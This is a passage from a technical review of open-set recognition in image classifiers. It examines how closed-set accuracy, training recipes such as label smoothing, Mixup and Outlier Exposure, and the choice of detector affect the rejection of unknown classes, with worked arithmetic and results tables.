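Even in this experiment, different kinds of label error at the same rate led to similar accuracy but different AUROCs, so accuracy did not determine rejection. Random errors lowered AUROC the most. Real errors lowered it less, probably because people confuse particular classes and images, so the network can learn to be less confident on those and stay confident elsewhere. Random errors make it less confident about everything.

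### How far the arithmetic goes

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that the advice to improve rejection by improving the classifier does not account for the confusion between mistakes and unknown classes. If mistakes fully explained the link, the gains that Vaze and colleagues got from better training would match what the equation predicts with both parts held fixed. Neither paper includes this check, but the published TinyImageNet figures are enough to do it.

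Better training raised accuracy there from 64.3% to 84.2% and the AUROC of MLS from 69.6% to 83.0%. Assume that mistakes score at chance, so $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is 50%. The starting figures then imply

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{69.6 - 0.357 \times 50}{0.643} = 80.5$$

If neither value changes, the AUROC at the higher accuracy should be

$$0.842 \times 80.5 + 0.158 \times 50 = 75.7$$

The arithmetic predicts a gain of 6.1 points, and the actual gain was 13.4. Under these assumptions, fewer mistakes explain 45% of the improvement.

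Vaze and colleagues also report OSCR, so we can drop the assumption about chance. Dividing OSCR by accuracy gives $A_{\text{correct}}$, and subtracting OSCR from AUROC and dividing by the error rate gives $A_{\text{mistake}}$. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over five splits into known and unknown classes.

| Training on TinyImageNet, scored with MLS | Accuracy | AUROC | $A_{\text{correct}}$ | $A_{\text{mistake}}$ |
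|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 64.3 | 69.6 | 79 | 53 |
| Improved recipe without label smoothing | 82.5 | 78.4 | 85 | 46 |
| Improved recipe with label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 88 | 55 |

Mistakes score close to chance in all three rows, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would predict. But $A_{\text{correct}}$ rose by nine points, so the better networks also separated the images they classified correctly from new classes more clearly. The rise in accuracy alone would have added 5.2 points of AUROC with the two values fixed at their starting levels, or 6.6 with them fixed at their final levels. Fewer mistakes therefore explain between 38% and 49% of the gain.

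Fewer mistakes explain a larger share of the AUROC rise if label smoothing is left out. Before that step, AUROC had risen by 8.8 points, and fewer mistakes explain between 54% and 81% of that rise. Much of the rise they can't explain on TinyImageNet therefore comes from label smoothing, which raised AUROC far more than accuracy.

Cen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with MSP on CIFAR-100. Augmentation and longer training raised accuracy from 59.4% to 73.3% and AUROC from 68.6% to 75.6%. $A_{\text{correct}}$ rose from 81.7% to 84.7%, while $A_{\text{mistake}}$ stayed at about 50%. By the same calculation, fewer mistakes explain about two thirds of the AUROC gain. Cen and colleagues also credit both fewer mistakes and better separation of correctly labelled images.

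Neither experiment establishes what happens with other scores and training recipes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested the same explanation on 56 networks and found that $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{mistake}}$ tend to rise and fall together.

The original SSB results can be split in the same way. The networks in those results had not been pretrained on labels for the unknown classes, so they avoid the weakness in the bird and aircraft test above. The estimates leave out cars because the networks misclassified only 3% of the known car images, so rounding errors would dominate the result.

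| MLS on the SSB | Accuracy | $A_{\text{correct}}$, Easy | $A_{\text{correct}}$, Hard | $A_{\text{mistake}}$, Easy | $A_{\text{mistake}}$, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 86.2 | 93 | 85 | 62 | 45 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 91.7 | 95 | 87 | 47 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 78.8 | 85 | 80 | 55 | 44 |

On the Hard classes, $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is below 50% in all three datasets, so an image from a new class usually scored higher than a known image that the network had mislabelled. This makes sense if Hard unknowns closely resemble one known class, while mistakes tend to be images that fit several classes about equally well. A threshold that rejects most of the Hard aircraft would also reject most of the mislabelled known aircraft. On ImageNet, the value may be low partly because many of the supposedly unknown photographs contain known objects, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

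### Should a system reject its own mistakes?

The equation treats low scores for mistakes as a fault because the ordinary AUROC rises when a detector accepts known images, including those it labels wrongly. Cen and colleagues argue that most users want mistakes to get low scores. If a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions mistakes one of them for another, its answer is as wrong as when it gives one of those five names to a sixth condition, and a doctor should look at both cases.

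Cen and colleagues study unified open-set recognition, a task Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021. The system should accept only the known images that it labels correctly, and reject both mistakes and unknown classes. Cen and colleagues scored the same methods on this task and on ordinary open-set recognition, and nearly all of them did better on the unified task. The ResNet50 with MSP had an AUROC of 84.9% on the unified task and 75.6% on the ordinary one. The network and its scores were the same, so the difference comes entirely from counting mistakes as images to reject.

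The two tasks also favour different detectors. In one test, Cen and colleagues gave detectors five example images of each unknown class. SSD compares an image's Mahalanobis distance to the known training images with its distance to the examples. FS-KNN makes the same comparison using nearest-neighbour distances. FS-KNNS, which Cen and colleagues designed for the unified task, combines FS-KNN with MSP. All three used the same pretrained ResNet50.

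| Detector (AUROC, %) | Ordinary task | Unified task | Correct images against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 97.9 | 95.0 | 70.1 |
| FS-KNN | 95.9 | 95.1 | 79.6 |
| FS-KNNS | 94.2 | 95.5 | 88.0 |

The ranking reverses completely, although the differences on the unified task are small. SSD gives mistakes fairly high scores, which helps when the goal is to accept them and hurts when the goal is to reject them.

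Training methods also differ in whether they help with mistakes, unknown classes or both. Outlier Exposure raised the ordinary AUROC of the ResNet50 from 75.6% to 84.4% with almost no change in accuracy. The unified AUROC rose less, from 84.9% to 88.8%, because the extra training images helped the network detect unknown classes but not its own mistakes. *OpenMix* (2023) reports the same limit and proposes a way to use such images for both purposes. Pretraining on a large image collection improved the separation of correctly classified images from both mistakes and unknown classes, and raised accuracy from 73.3% to 86.4%.

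Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues take a similar position in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that researchers often say out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to prevent wrong answers, but then measure only how well a method detects images from another dataset. They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the share of accepted images that the system gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. Lower is better.

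The five birds show how AURC differs from AUROC. From highest score to lowest, they are a correctly labelled bird, the mislabelled one, an unknown one, another correctly labelled one and another unknown one. As the threshold falls and the system accepts one more bird each time, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, which average 45%. If the classifier had labelled the second bird correctly, the average would be 20%, but the AUROC would still be 83%.

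By this measure, none of the tested methods beat plain softmax scores (MSP) across the full range of errors, which included mistakes on ordinary test images, blurred or noisy photographs, and new classes. MLS in particular does well on only some kinds of error. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it had a lower (better) AURC than MSP when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 (22.6% against 23.8%), but a much higher one on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, where the only errors are mistakes (2.4% against 1.4%).

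There is still a case for separating mistakes from unknown classes. If a detector gives both kinds of image the same low score, a wildlife survey looking for unrecorded species would waste time on poor photographs of common ones, and a company adding new products to its classifier couldn't tell which images are really new. In the supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room*, 16 of the 20 detectors were better at finding mistakes among known images than at finding unknown images. Only GRAM and the two Mahalanobis methods were better at finding unknown images.

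Even Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving mistakes out when a test concerns only new classes. They argue that rewarding a detector for accepting a mistake makes no sense, and that penalising it would blur the focus on new classes. The choice of measure therefore depends on what the system should do with a mistake.

| Measure | Treatment of a mistake | Direct effect of higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
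| AUROC | Should score above unknown images | Improves it when mistakes score lower than correct images |
| OSCR | Earns nothing, whatever its score | Improves it |
| AUROC on the unified task | Should score below correct images | Only changes the mix of images to reject |
| AURC | Counts as an error if accepted | Improves it |
| $A_{\text{correct}}$ | Left out | None |

*OpenAUC*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, defines a measure equal to accuracy times $A_{\text{correct}}$. It is the share of pairs of one known and one unknown image in which the model classifies the known image correctly and gives it the higher score. Like OSCR, it suits a user who wants one figure for the whole task, but a rise in it could come from either factor.

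$A_{\text{correct}}$ is the most direct measure of whether rejection improves beyond the effect of having fewer mistakes. It is also flawed, because it uses only the images each classifier labels correctly, and these differ between classifiers. A weak classifier may label only the easy images correctly, and these tend to score high, while a stronger one also gets harder images right. The rise in $A_{\text{correct}}$ on TinyImageNet may therefore understate how much the networks improved. Comparing two classifiers only on the images that both label correctly would remove this problem.

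## When does higher accuracy stop helping?

On ImageNet, higher accuracy goes with better rejection only up to about the level of a plainly trained network. Beyond that, the effect depends on how the extra accuracy is gained. Training recipes that only distort the images leave rejection about the same, while recipes that blend different images or soften the labels usually make it worse. Most of this evidence comes from one study of 56 networks. An earlier study also found a reversal at large scale, but it compared only three training methods.

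### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

Most comparisons of accuracy and rejection mix the effect of training with the effects of architecture, size or dataset. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger held all three fixed by collecting 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, each trained only on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes.

They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, retuning the detectors' settings for each one. The unknown images came from eight test sets in four categories: near (the Hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO), far (wildlife photographs, textures and OpenImage-O), extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor). The table groups the networks by how they were trained and gives each group's range of results, with AUROC averaged over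 all detectors and test sets.

| Training | Networks | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 76.2 | about 89 |
| Adversarial | 15 | 54.6 to 75.9 | 70.6 to 88.9 |
| Mixup or CutMix | 2 | 77.6 and 78.6 | 84.1 and 79.7 |
| Other augmentation methods | 20 | 60.2 to 78.2 | 84.2 to 89.7 |
| Contrastive or self-supervised | 7 | 69.0 to 77.4 | 79.0 to 88.0 |
| Modern high-accuracy recipes | 10 | 77.5 to 80.9 | 74.3 to 86.7 |
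| Filters left at random values | 1 | 74.9 | 79.8 |

Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to fool the network. It makes a network harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC rises with accuracy up to the plain network's 76.19% and then declines. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.38 for networks up to that accuracy, −0.082 for networks above it and 0.04 overall. The pattern appears in all four groups of test sets and when the false acceptance rate replaces AUROC.

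The near-zero correlation of −0.082 understates the decline. The paper reports it as highly significant, which would be impossible with one point for each of the 26 networks above the plain one. The calculation must therefore treat each combination of network, detector and test set as a separate point, so differences between easy and hard test sets outweigh differences between networks. Averaging each network's AUROC from the paper's list of results before computing the correlation gives about 0.7 for the 29 networks below the plain one and about −0.5 for the 26 above it.

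The decline depends on the recipe more than on the accuracy. Thirteen of the 26 networks above the plain one used augmentation methods other than Mixup or CutMix, and their average AUROC stayed between 86.4% and 89.7%. The other thirteen scored between 74.3% and 86.7%. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can be far apart:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, which blends distorted copies of one image | 77.6 | 89.7 |
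| Mixup, which blends different images | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| A3, a short modern recipe | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| A1, a long modern recipe | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| A1h, a variant of A1 | 80.2 | 75.7 |

A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and by nine points in AUROC.

### The detector has to suit the network

The average over 21 detectors also hides large differences between them. AUROC rises steeply with accuracy for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and for GEN, which scores how widely the predicted probabilities are spread. It rises only modestly for nearest neighbours (KNN). Above the plain network's accuracy, AUROC falls sharply for SCALE and ReAct, which reshape the network's activations before scoring. It barely falls for GEN and GRAM, and it doesn't fall at all for KLM, which compares the predicted probabilities with the usual pattern for each class.

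Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC among its sources. The group of test sets explains 34%, since digits are much easier to reject than unfamiliar dog breeds. The match between network and detector explains 21%, more than the choice of network (10%) and the choice of detector (7%) together. Without the near group, where every method struggles, the match explains about a third.

Researchers tend to develop detectors on the plain ResNet-50, and several detectors work best there. ReAct relies on unknown images producing a few unusually large activations, and a different training recipe can change that pattern. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21. GRAM came next at 6.5 and was much steadier, losing only 1.7 points on average from the plain network to the others.

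Calibration was no better than accuracy at predicting AUROC. The overall correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17, and nearly all of that came from the adversarially trained networks. One modern recipe, D, had a lower calibration error than the plain network (3.0 against 3.6 points) but an average AUROC of only 83.5%.

### Do fewer mistakes explain the rise?

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether accuracy helps because known images that a network labels incorrectly get low scores. The table gives the average AUROC over the 56 networks when the known images include only those the network labels correctly, or only those it labels incorrectly.

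| Detector (AUROC, %) | Correct images against unknown | Mistakes against unknown | Correct images against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

GRAM gives mistakes the same scores as correct images, so removing mistakes can't improve it. MSP has a gap of 23 points. If both of its values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from the weakest network's 54.6% to the plain network's 76.2% would add 5.0 points of AUROC:

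$$(0.762 - 0.546) \times 23.0 = 5.0$$

Raising accuracy further to 80.9%, the highest in the study, would add only 1.1 points. Making fewer mistakes therefore helps a weak network a lot but a good one only a little. For a good network, a modest loss in how well it separates correctly classified images from unknown ones is enough to cancel the benefit.

The two values also rise and fall together across the networks, with a correlation of 0.87. Krumpl and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors do more than find mistakes. It does rule out the idea that accuracy changes AUROC only through the number of mistakes, because then both values would stay the same from network to network. But some correlation is inevitable, because both are calculated by comparing known images with the same unknown images, so higher scores for the unknown images lower both.

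Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix show little or no gap. Their detectors separate unknown images about equally well from known images the network misclassifies and from those it classifies correctly.

### How far the 56 networks generalise

The rising half of the curve depends heavily on adversarial training, which was used for 15 of the 29 networks less accurate than the plain one, including the two least accurate. Adversarial training also squeezes the logits together, which could harm rejection whether or not accuracy fell. The network whose filters stayed at random values had 74.9% accuracy, close to the plain network's, but an AUROC of only 79.8%.

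The study used one architecture, so it can't confirm or contradict the correlations of 0.99 and 1.00 that Vaze and colleagues found when they compared small and large ResNets. Larger networks trained with the same recipe may well keep improving at both closed-set classification and open-set rejection.

The original claim also concerned MSP and the maximum logit score (MLS), but the headline correlations average these two with 19 other detectors. In the published results, MSP improves steeply with accuracy among models less accurate than the plain network. Above the plain network's accuracy, further gains do not reliably improve MLS, as the Mixup and CutMix results below show.

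Krumpl and colleagues also tested four versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, again trained only on the 1,000 classes. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at rejection. Methods based on distances or feature statistics still worked well, while those that reshape activations did much worse than on the ResNets. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the reversed feature norms that other researchers have found in transformers.

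### Outlier exposure and the reversal at large scale

Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues, including Vaze and Han from the 2021 study, had reported that accuracy and detection move together on small datasets but in opposite directions on large ones. They compared three training methods: ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL+CS and Outlier Exposure.

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the loss. For each known training image $x$ with class $y$, the network also sees an outlier $x'$, an image from outside the known classes:

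$$L = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \lambda \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. With three classes, the new term is 1.10 if the network gives each class a probability of one third for the outlier, and 2.03 if it gives one class 90% and the others 5% each. Training therefore pushes the logits of an outlier closer together, and the network can achieve this by giving outliers short feature vectors.

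The outliers in the small tests were 300,000 images of non-CIFAR classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied the CIFAR photographs. Wang and colleagues also tried YFCC15M, 15 million photographs from the web. The table shows results with MLS. The open-set columns average the four small benchmarks, and the other columns are for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six unrelated datasets.

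| Training (%) | Accuracy, open-set tests | AUROC, open-set tests | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 90.3 | 95.5 | 94.4 |
| ARPL+CS | 94.3 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 95.1 |
| Outlier Exposure, tiny images | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 98.6 |
| Outlier Exposure, web photographs | 95.0 | 88.6 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

With tiny images, Outlier Exposure scores close to the maximum on unrelated datasets, with 99.2% on house numbers and 98.8% on textures. It also scores 99.3% on CIFAR+10, compared with 95.6% for ordinary training. On TinyImageNet it scores 80.2%, slightly below ordinary training.

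The choice of outliers explains much of this success. Wang and colleagues found that detection was worse on sets of test images that were farther from the outliers. In the small tests, the images most similar to a test image were usually among the outliers, so the network had in effect already trained on the test images. Replacing the tiny images with web photographs lowered the average open-set AUROC by five points.

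The positive relation on small datasets has exceptions. It holds for the open-set averages of the three main training methods, but Outlier Exposure with web photographs has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. On the unrelated datasets, ordinary training is the most accurate of the three main methods and the worst at detection. In a supplementary experiment, one training schedule gave ARPL+CS lower accuracy than another (91.0% versus 93.0%) but higher AUROC (95.1% versus 90.2%).

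The negative relation at large scale is based on the same three training methods. With three points, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.997 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level. Wang and colleagues added three versions of CLIP to the plot for reference, and only the one with a new final layer trained on fixed features fell near the line.

Nor does Outlier Exposure fail on every large test. The table compares it with ordinary training on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, using MLS.

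| AUROC (%), Easy / Hard | Ordinary | Outliers from scene photographs | Outliers from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Training with scene photographs as outliers slightly improved rejection on ImageNet, the largest of the four tests, but lowered it by nine points on the Easy birds, which have only 100 known classes. The failure thus seems to depend less on scale than on whether the outliers resemble the unknown classes, since learning to reject beaches and kitchens doesn't help a network reject a new bird species.

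van den Bergh and colleagues dispute that the choice of images is the whole explanation, because their classifier with one additional output did not lose performance on exactly the same images. They also blame the shortening of feature vectors, which spreads from the outliers to similar known classes.

To reproduce the problem on a small scale, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits, with outliers that closely resembled 1s and 9s. With Outlier Exposure and a related method, the networks accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the scoring rule, but more than 96% of the digits without lookalikes. With training methods that don't shorten features, they accepted and correctly labelled between 84% and 98% of each digit.

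On the difficult ImageNet splits, the networks trained with Outlier Exposure still separated known from unknown images well with MSP, but much of what they lost was accuracy on the known classes. Accuracy can therefore fall while AUROC stays high, which a single trend line relating the two would not show.

### Blended images and softened labels

Three techniques in modern training recipes split labels between classes. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a picture might count as 70% heron and 30% stork. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by area. Label smoothing takes part of every label from the correct class and spreads it equally over all classes.

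All three limit how far apart the logits should be. Ordinary labels set no such limit, which is why training keeps lengthening the features of correctly labelled images. With label smoothing of strength $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit leads the others by exactly

$$\Delta = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, a common value, the best lead is 9.1. With 100 bird species and a strength of 0.3, which Bahavan and colleagues adopted from Vaze and colleagues, it is 5.5. With the 20 TinyImageNet classes and the very strong smoothing of 0.9 in the 2021 study, it is only 1.2. In the blended heron, the best lead over the stork is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85.

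Krumpl and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with versions trained using Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, a recipe that combines both with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over training. The feature vectors became shorter and less varied at each step from the plain network to TorchVision 2. With that recipe, the share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times higher than in the plain network. The table shows the false acceptance rate on wildlife photographs.

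| Training | Accuracy (%) | False acceptance, MLS (%) | False acceptance, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

Accuracy rises at each step while rejection gets worse, even with MLS, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommended. This happens because the highest logits of known images moved closer to those of the wildlife photographs, so the scores overlap more. Narrow logits alone can't be the cause, since the false acceptance rate depends only on the order of the scores. Known objects hidden in the test images can't be the cause either, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found them in only 2.5% of this set.

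Mixup did less harm when the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the AUROC of MLS on the unrelated datasets from 94.4% to 86.6%. On the open-set benchmarks, accuracy rose by a similar amount and AUROC rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. These benchmarks separate classes within one dataset, so they are the closest tests of the original claim, and their results still supported it with Mixup.

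Older results for CutMix show the opposite. *CutMix* (2019), which introduced the technique, reports that it improved detection on seven sets of unfamiliar images, most of all on random noise. Mixup and Cutout also improved classification in that experiment but made detection much worse. The disagreement may come from the architecture (a PyramidNet-200), the scale or the inclusion of noise among the tests.

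How a recipe uses Mixup also matters. *RegMixup* (2022) keeps the ordinary loss and adds Mixup as an extra term instead of training on blended images alone. It reports that alternating Mixup with CutMix gives very high accuracy but less competitive out-of-distribution detection. Among the 56 ResNets, the one trained with RegMixup had an average AUROC of 88.1%, against 84.1% for ordinary Mixup, though it was 0.9 points less accurate.

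### Does label smoothing help or hurt?

None of the 56 networks used label smoothing alone, so they can't isolate its effect, and the direct evidence conflicts. Vaze and colleagues gained 4.6 points of AUROC from label smoothing on TinyImageNet. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that it consistently made classifiers worse at separating their own mistakes from correct answers, across a range of large tasks and architectures.

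One study traced the harm from label smoothing to the highest logit. Smoothing lowers this logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which brings the scores of correct predictions and mistakes closer together. Rescaling the logits after training recovered the lost performance. The study tested mistakes on known classes, but unknown images also tend to get uncertain predictions, so smoothing could bring their scores closer to those of known images in the same way.

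In the newest comparison, from October 2026, label smoothing mostly helped. Bahavan and colleagues trained models with and without it on the fine-grained parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and scored them with MSP. They used supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away.

| AUROC (%) | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
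|---|---|---|
| Birds, Easy | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| Birds, Hard | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Aircraft, Easy | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| Aircraft, Hard | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Cars, Easy | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Cars, Hard | 78.8 | 78.7 |

Smoothing added about two to three points on four of the six tests and made little difference on the Hard aircraft and cars tests. Results varied by roughly a point between training runs, so these modest gains are probably real.

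The SmoothOperator method varies the smoothing strength by image, smoothing more when an image is clearly distinct from other classes and less when it is ambiguous. For the contrastive networks, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points and changed AUROC by −0.4 to +1.8 points.

Smoothing may have helped here because Bahavan and colleagues depart from the ordinary recipe and smooth the labels only while the network learns its features. They then freeze the features and train the final layer on ordinary labels, so nothing in that stage limits the logits. If smoothing improves the features but damages the logits, it could help in two-stage training and hurt in single-stage training. This would also fit the finding that rescaling the logits repairs the damage. However, this explanation would not account for the gain on TinyImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues smoothed the labels in a single stage.

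### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies covered different parts of one curve, with the positive correlations coming from the rising part and Wang and colleagues' negative correlation from the falling part. That can't be quite right, because the falling part isn't a single curve: networks with an accuracy of about 77.5% have AUROCs that span more than ten points.

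The results fit together better if accuracy is a proxy for what a network has learned. Training a weak network for longer or on more data improves both accuracy and rejection because the network learns better features. A well-trained network has only a few points of accuracy left to gain, and a training recipe can gain them by changing the labels, which also changes the scale of the logits. That scale doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest. But scores such as MLS compare logits between images, so a change in scale that affects known and unknown images differently can make these scores much worse at separating the two.

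This may also explain why Vaze and colleagues saw no reversal. Their improved recipe used no Mixup or CutMix. It did use RandAugment, but that did little harm to the ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 77.7% and an average AUROC of 88.8%. Their recipe and TorchVision 2 both use strong augmentation and label smoothing, but the effect of label smoothing seems to depend on its strength, the number of classes and the other techniques used with it.

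Choosing a more accurate network without considering its training recipe can make rejection much worse. Suppose an operator replaces the plain ResNet-50 with the TorchVision 2 version, keeps MLS as the score and resets the threshold to accept 95% of known images. Among 1,000 photographs of known classes, the new network labels about 47 more correctly before any rejection. Among 1,000 wildlife photographs of unknown classes, it accepts 775, compared with 306 for the old network.

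## Is rejecting unknown classes a separate ability?

The word "separate" has at least three meanings here. It can mean that rejection varies while accuracy stays fixed. It can mean that rejection needs information that training on labelled known classes doesn't supply. Or it can mean that a network needs training aimed specifically at rejection, because learning to label the known classes isn't enough.

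Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a bird classifier's features might record leg colour while its final layer doesn't use it. A better scoring rule could then improve rejection at the same accuracy, even though no information was missing and the training objective was ordinary. Alternatively, a network might first learn to label thousands of other species. This would give it information about many more birds, even though labelling was its only training objective throughout.

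Comparing equally accurate networks tests whether the ability to reject unknown classes varies independently of accuracy. Testing what a network's features contain can reveal missing information, and comparing ordinary with specialised training gives evidence on whether rejection needs its own training objective.

### Rejection at fixed accuracy

Rejection clearly can vary while accuracy stays fixed. Changing the scoring rule on a trained network can move AUROC by tens of points, but this is evidence more about the rules than about the networks, since a poor rule can fail to use what a network has learned. The two modern ResNet-50 training recipes are better evidence, because their accuracy is almost equal but their AUROCs differ by nine points with the same set of scoring rules.

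Even a high correlation leaves room for such differences. If networks scatter evenly around a straight line with correlation $r$, the spread of AUROC among equally accurate networks is

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

times the spread among all of them. For the correlations that Vaze and colleagues reported, this is 31% at 0.95, 47% at 0.88 and 78% at 0.63. Accuracy therefore leaves about a third of the spread in place even in the best of these cases.

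In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against AUROC for 54 ImageNet networks with nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, using MSP as the score and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown images. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%, then varied much more. It jumped for the best vision transformers and ConvNeXts while accuracy hardly changed. Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the unknown classes in the test. Rejection did vary here at nearly the same accuracy, but users can't count on such a gain if their unknown classes are absent from the pretraining data.

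### The case for a single ability

The full title of the 2021 paper is phrased as a question about whether a good closed-set classifier is "all you need" for open-set recognition. The argument that it is has three premises: accuracy and rejection correlate strongly, better ordinary training removes the advantage of specialised methods, and both abilities have the same cause.

The correlation suggests that rejection does not vary independently of closed-set accuracy. If the two abilities were unrelated, years of work on classification would not have improved rejection. But the correlation describes the networks people have built, most of which came from similar training recipes aimed at the same goal. Among the 56 versions of ResNet-50, whose recipes differ far more, the overall correlation was 0.04.

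If rejection needed its own training objective, a network trained with one should keep its lead over an equally accurate ordinary network, but ARPL+CS ended 0.03 points behind. Vaze and colleagues compared only methods that use no extra data for training or for choosing a model. They left out a strong method by Kong and Ramanan because it used real images of unknown classes to select its final model. Their result therefore applies only to specialised objectives that work without any knowledge of the unknown classes, and it covers too few of those to rule out a better one. With extra images, van den Bergh and colleagues' classifier with one additional output did beat ordinary training, even on ImageNet.

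Better features are a more plausible common cause of closed-set accuracy and open-set rejection than the calibration that Vaze and colleagues proposed. But a common cause doesn't show that one ability supplies everything the other needs. Fit people tend to be better at both running and swimming, for example, but a good runner may still not know how to swim.

Vaze and colleagues concluded only that they had "insufficient evidence to reject" the question in their title, and they called open-set recognition a critical problem that needs more investigation. As in a statistical test, failing to reject a claim doesn't confirm it. Their evidence put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a special method, which was fair given the weak baselines of the time.

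### Features that classification training discards

The strongest reason to think that information goes missing is that classification training drops details that don't separate the known classes, which is why Yoshihashi and colleagues expected a conflict. In an invented example, species P has a curved bill, species Q has a straight one, and both have grey legs. Bill shape is +1 if curved and −1 if straight, and leg colour is +1 if yellow and −1 if grey. Each species' logit is a weighted sum of these two numbers, and all the weights start at zero.

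For one training image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight that links feature $j$ to class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{c,j}} = (p_c - y_c)\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of the feature, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities start at 0.5. For P's leg weight, an image of P gives a slope of (0.5 − 1) × (−1) = +0.5, and an image of Q gives (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −0.5. With equal numbers of P and Q images, these slopes cancel throughout training, so the leg weight stays at zero. For P's bill weight, both slopes are −0.5, so that weight grows.

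The finished classifier labels every P and Q correctly. It then receives a photograph of species X, which has a curved bill and yellow legs. X gets the same logits as P, so no score calculated from those logits can tell them apart, and more photographs of P and Q wouldn't help.

If a third known species, R, has a straight bill and yellow legs, the network also has to learn leg colour, because that is what separates Q from R. The table uses assumed weights. In the two-species classifier, the weights on the bill are +1 for P and −1 for Q, and the weights on leg colour are 0. In the three-species classifier, each species' weights equal its own codes for bill shape and leg colour.

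| Species | Bill | Legs | Highest logit, P and Q known | Highest logit, P, Q and R known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| X | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

With three known species, MLS separates X perfectly. Closed-set accuracy was 100% before and after, so it did not reflect the improvement. The gain came from a new distinction among the known classes, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict, without any change to the training objective.

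Real networks start from random weights and pass on some information about everything in the image, so they rarely discard a feature this completely. Li and colleagues found a nearly complete case in a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the features it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks takes little more than telling animals from machines, which doesn't help separate dogs from cats. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it gave to real trucks.

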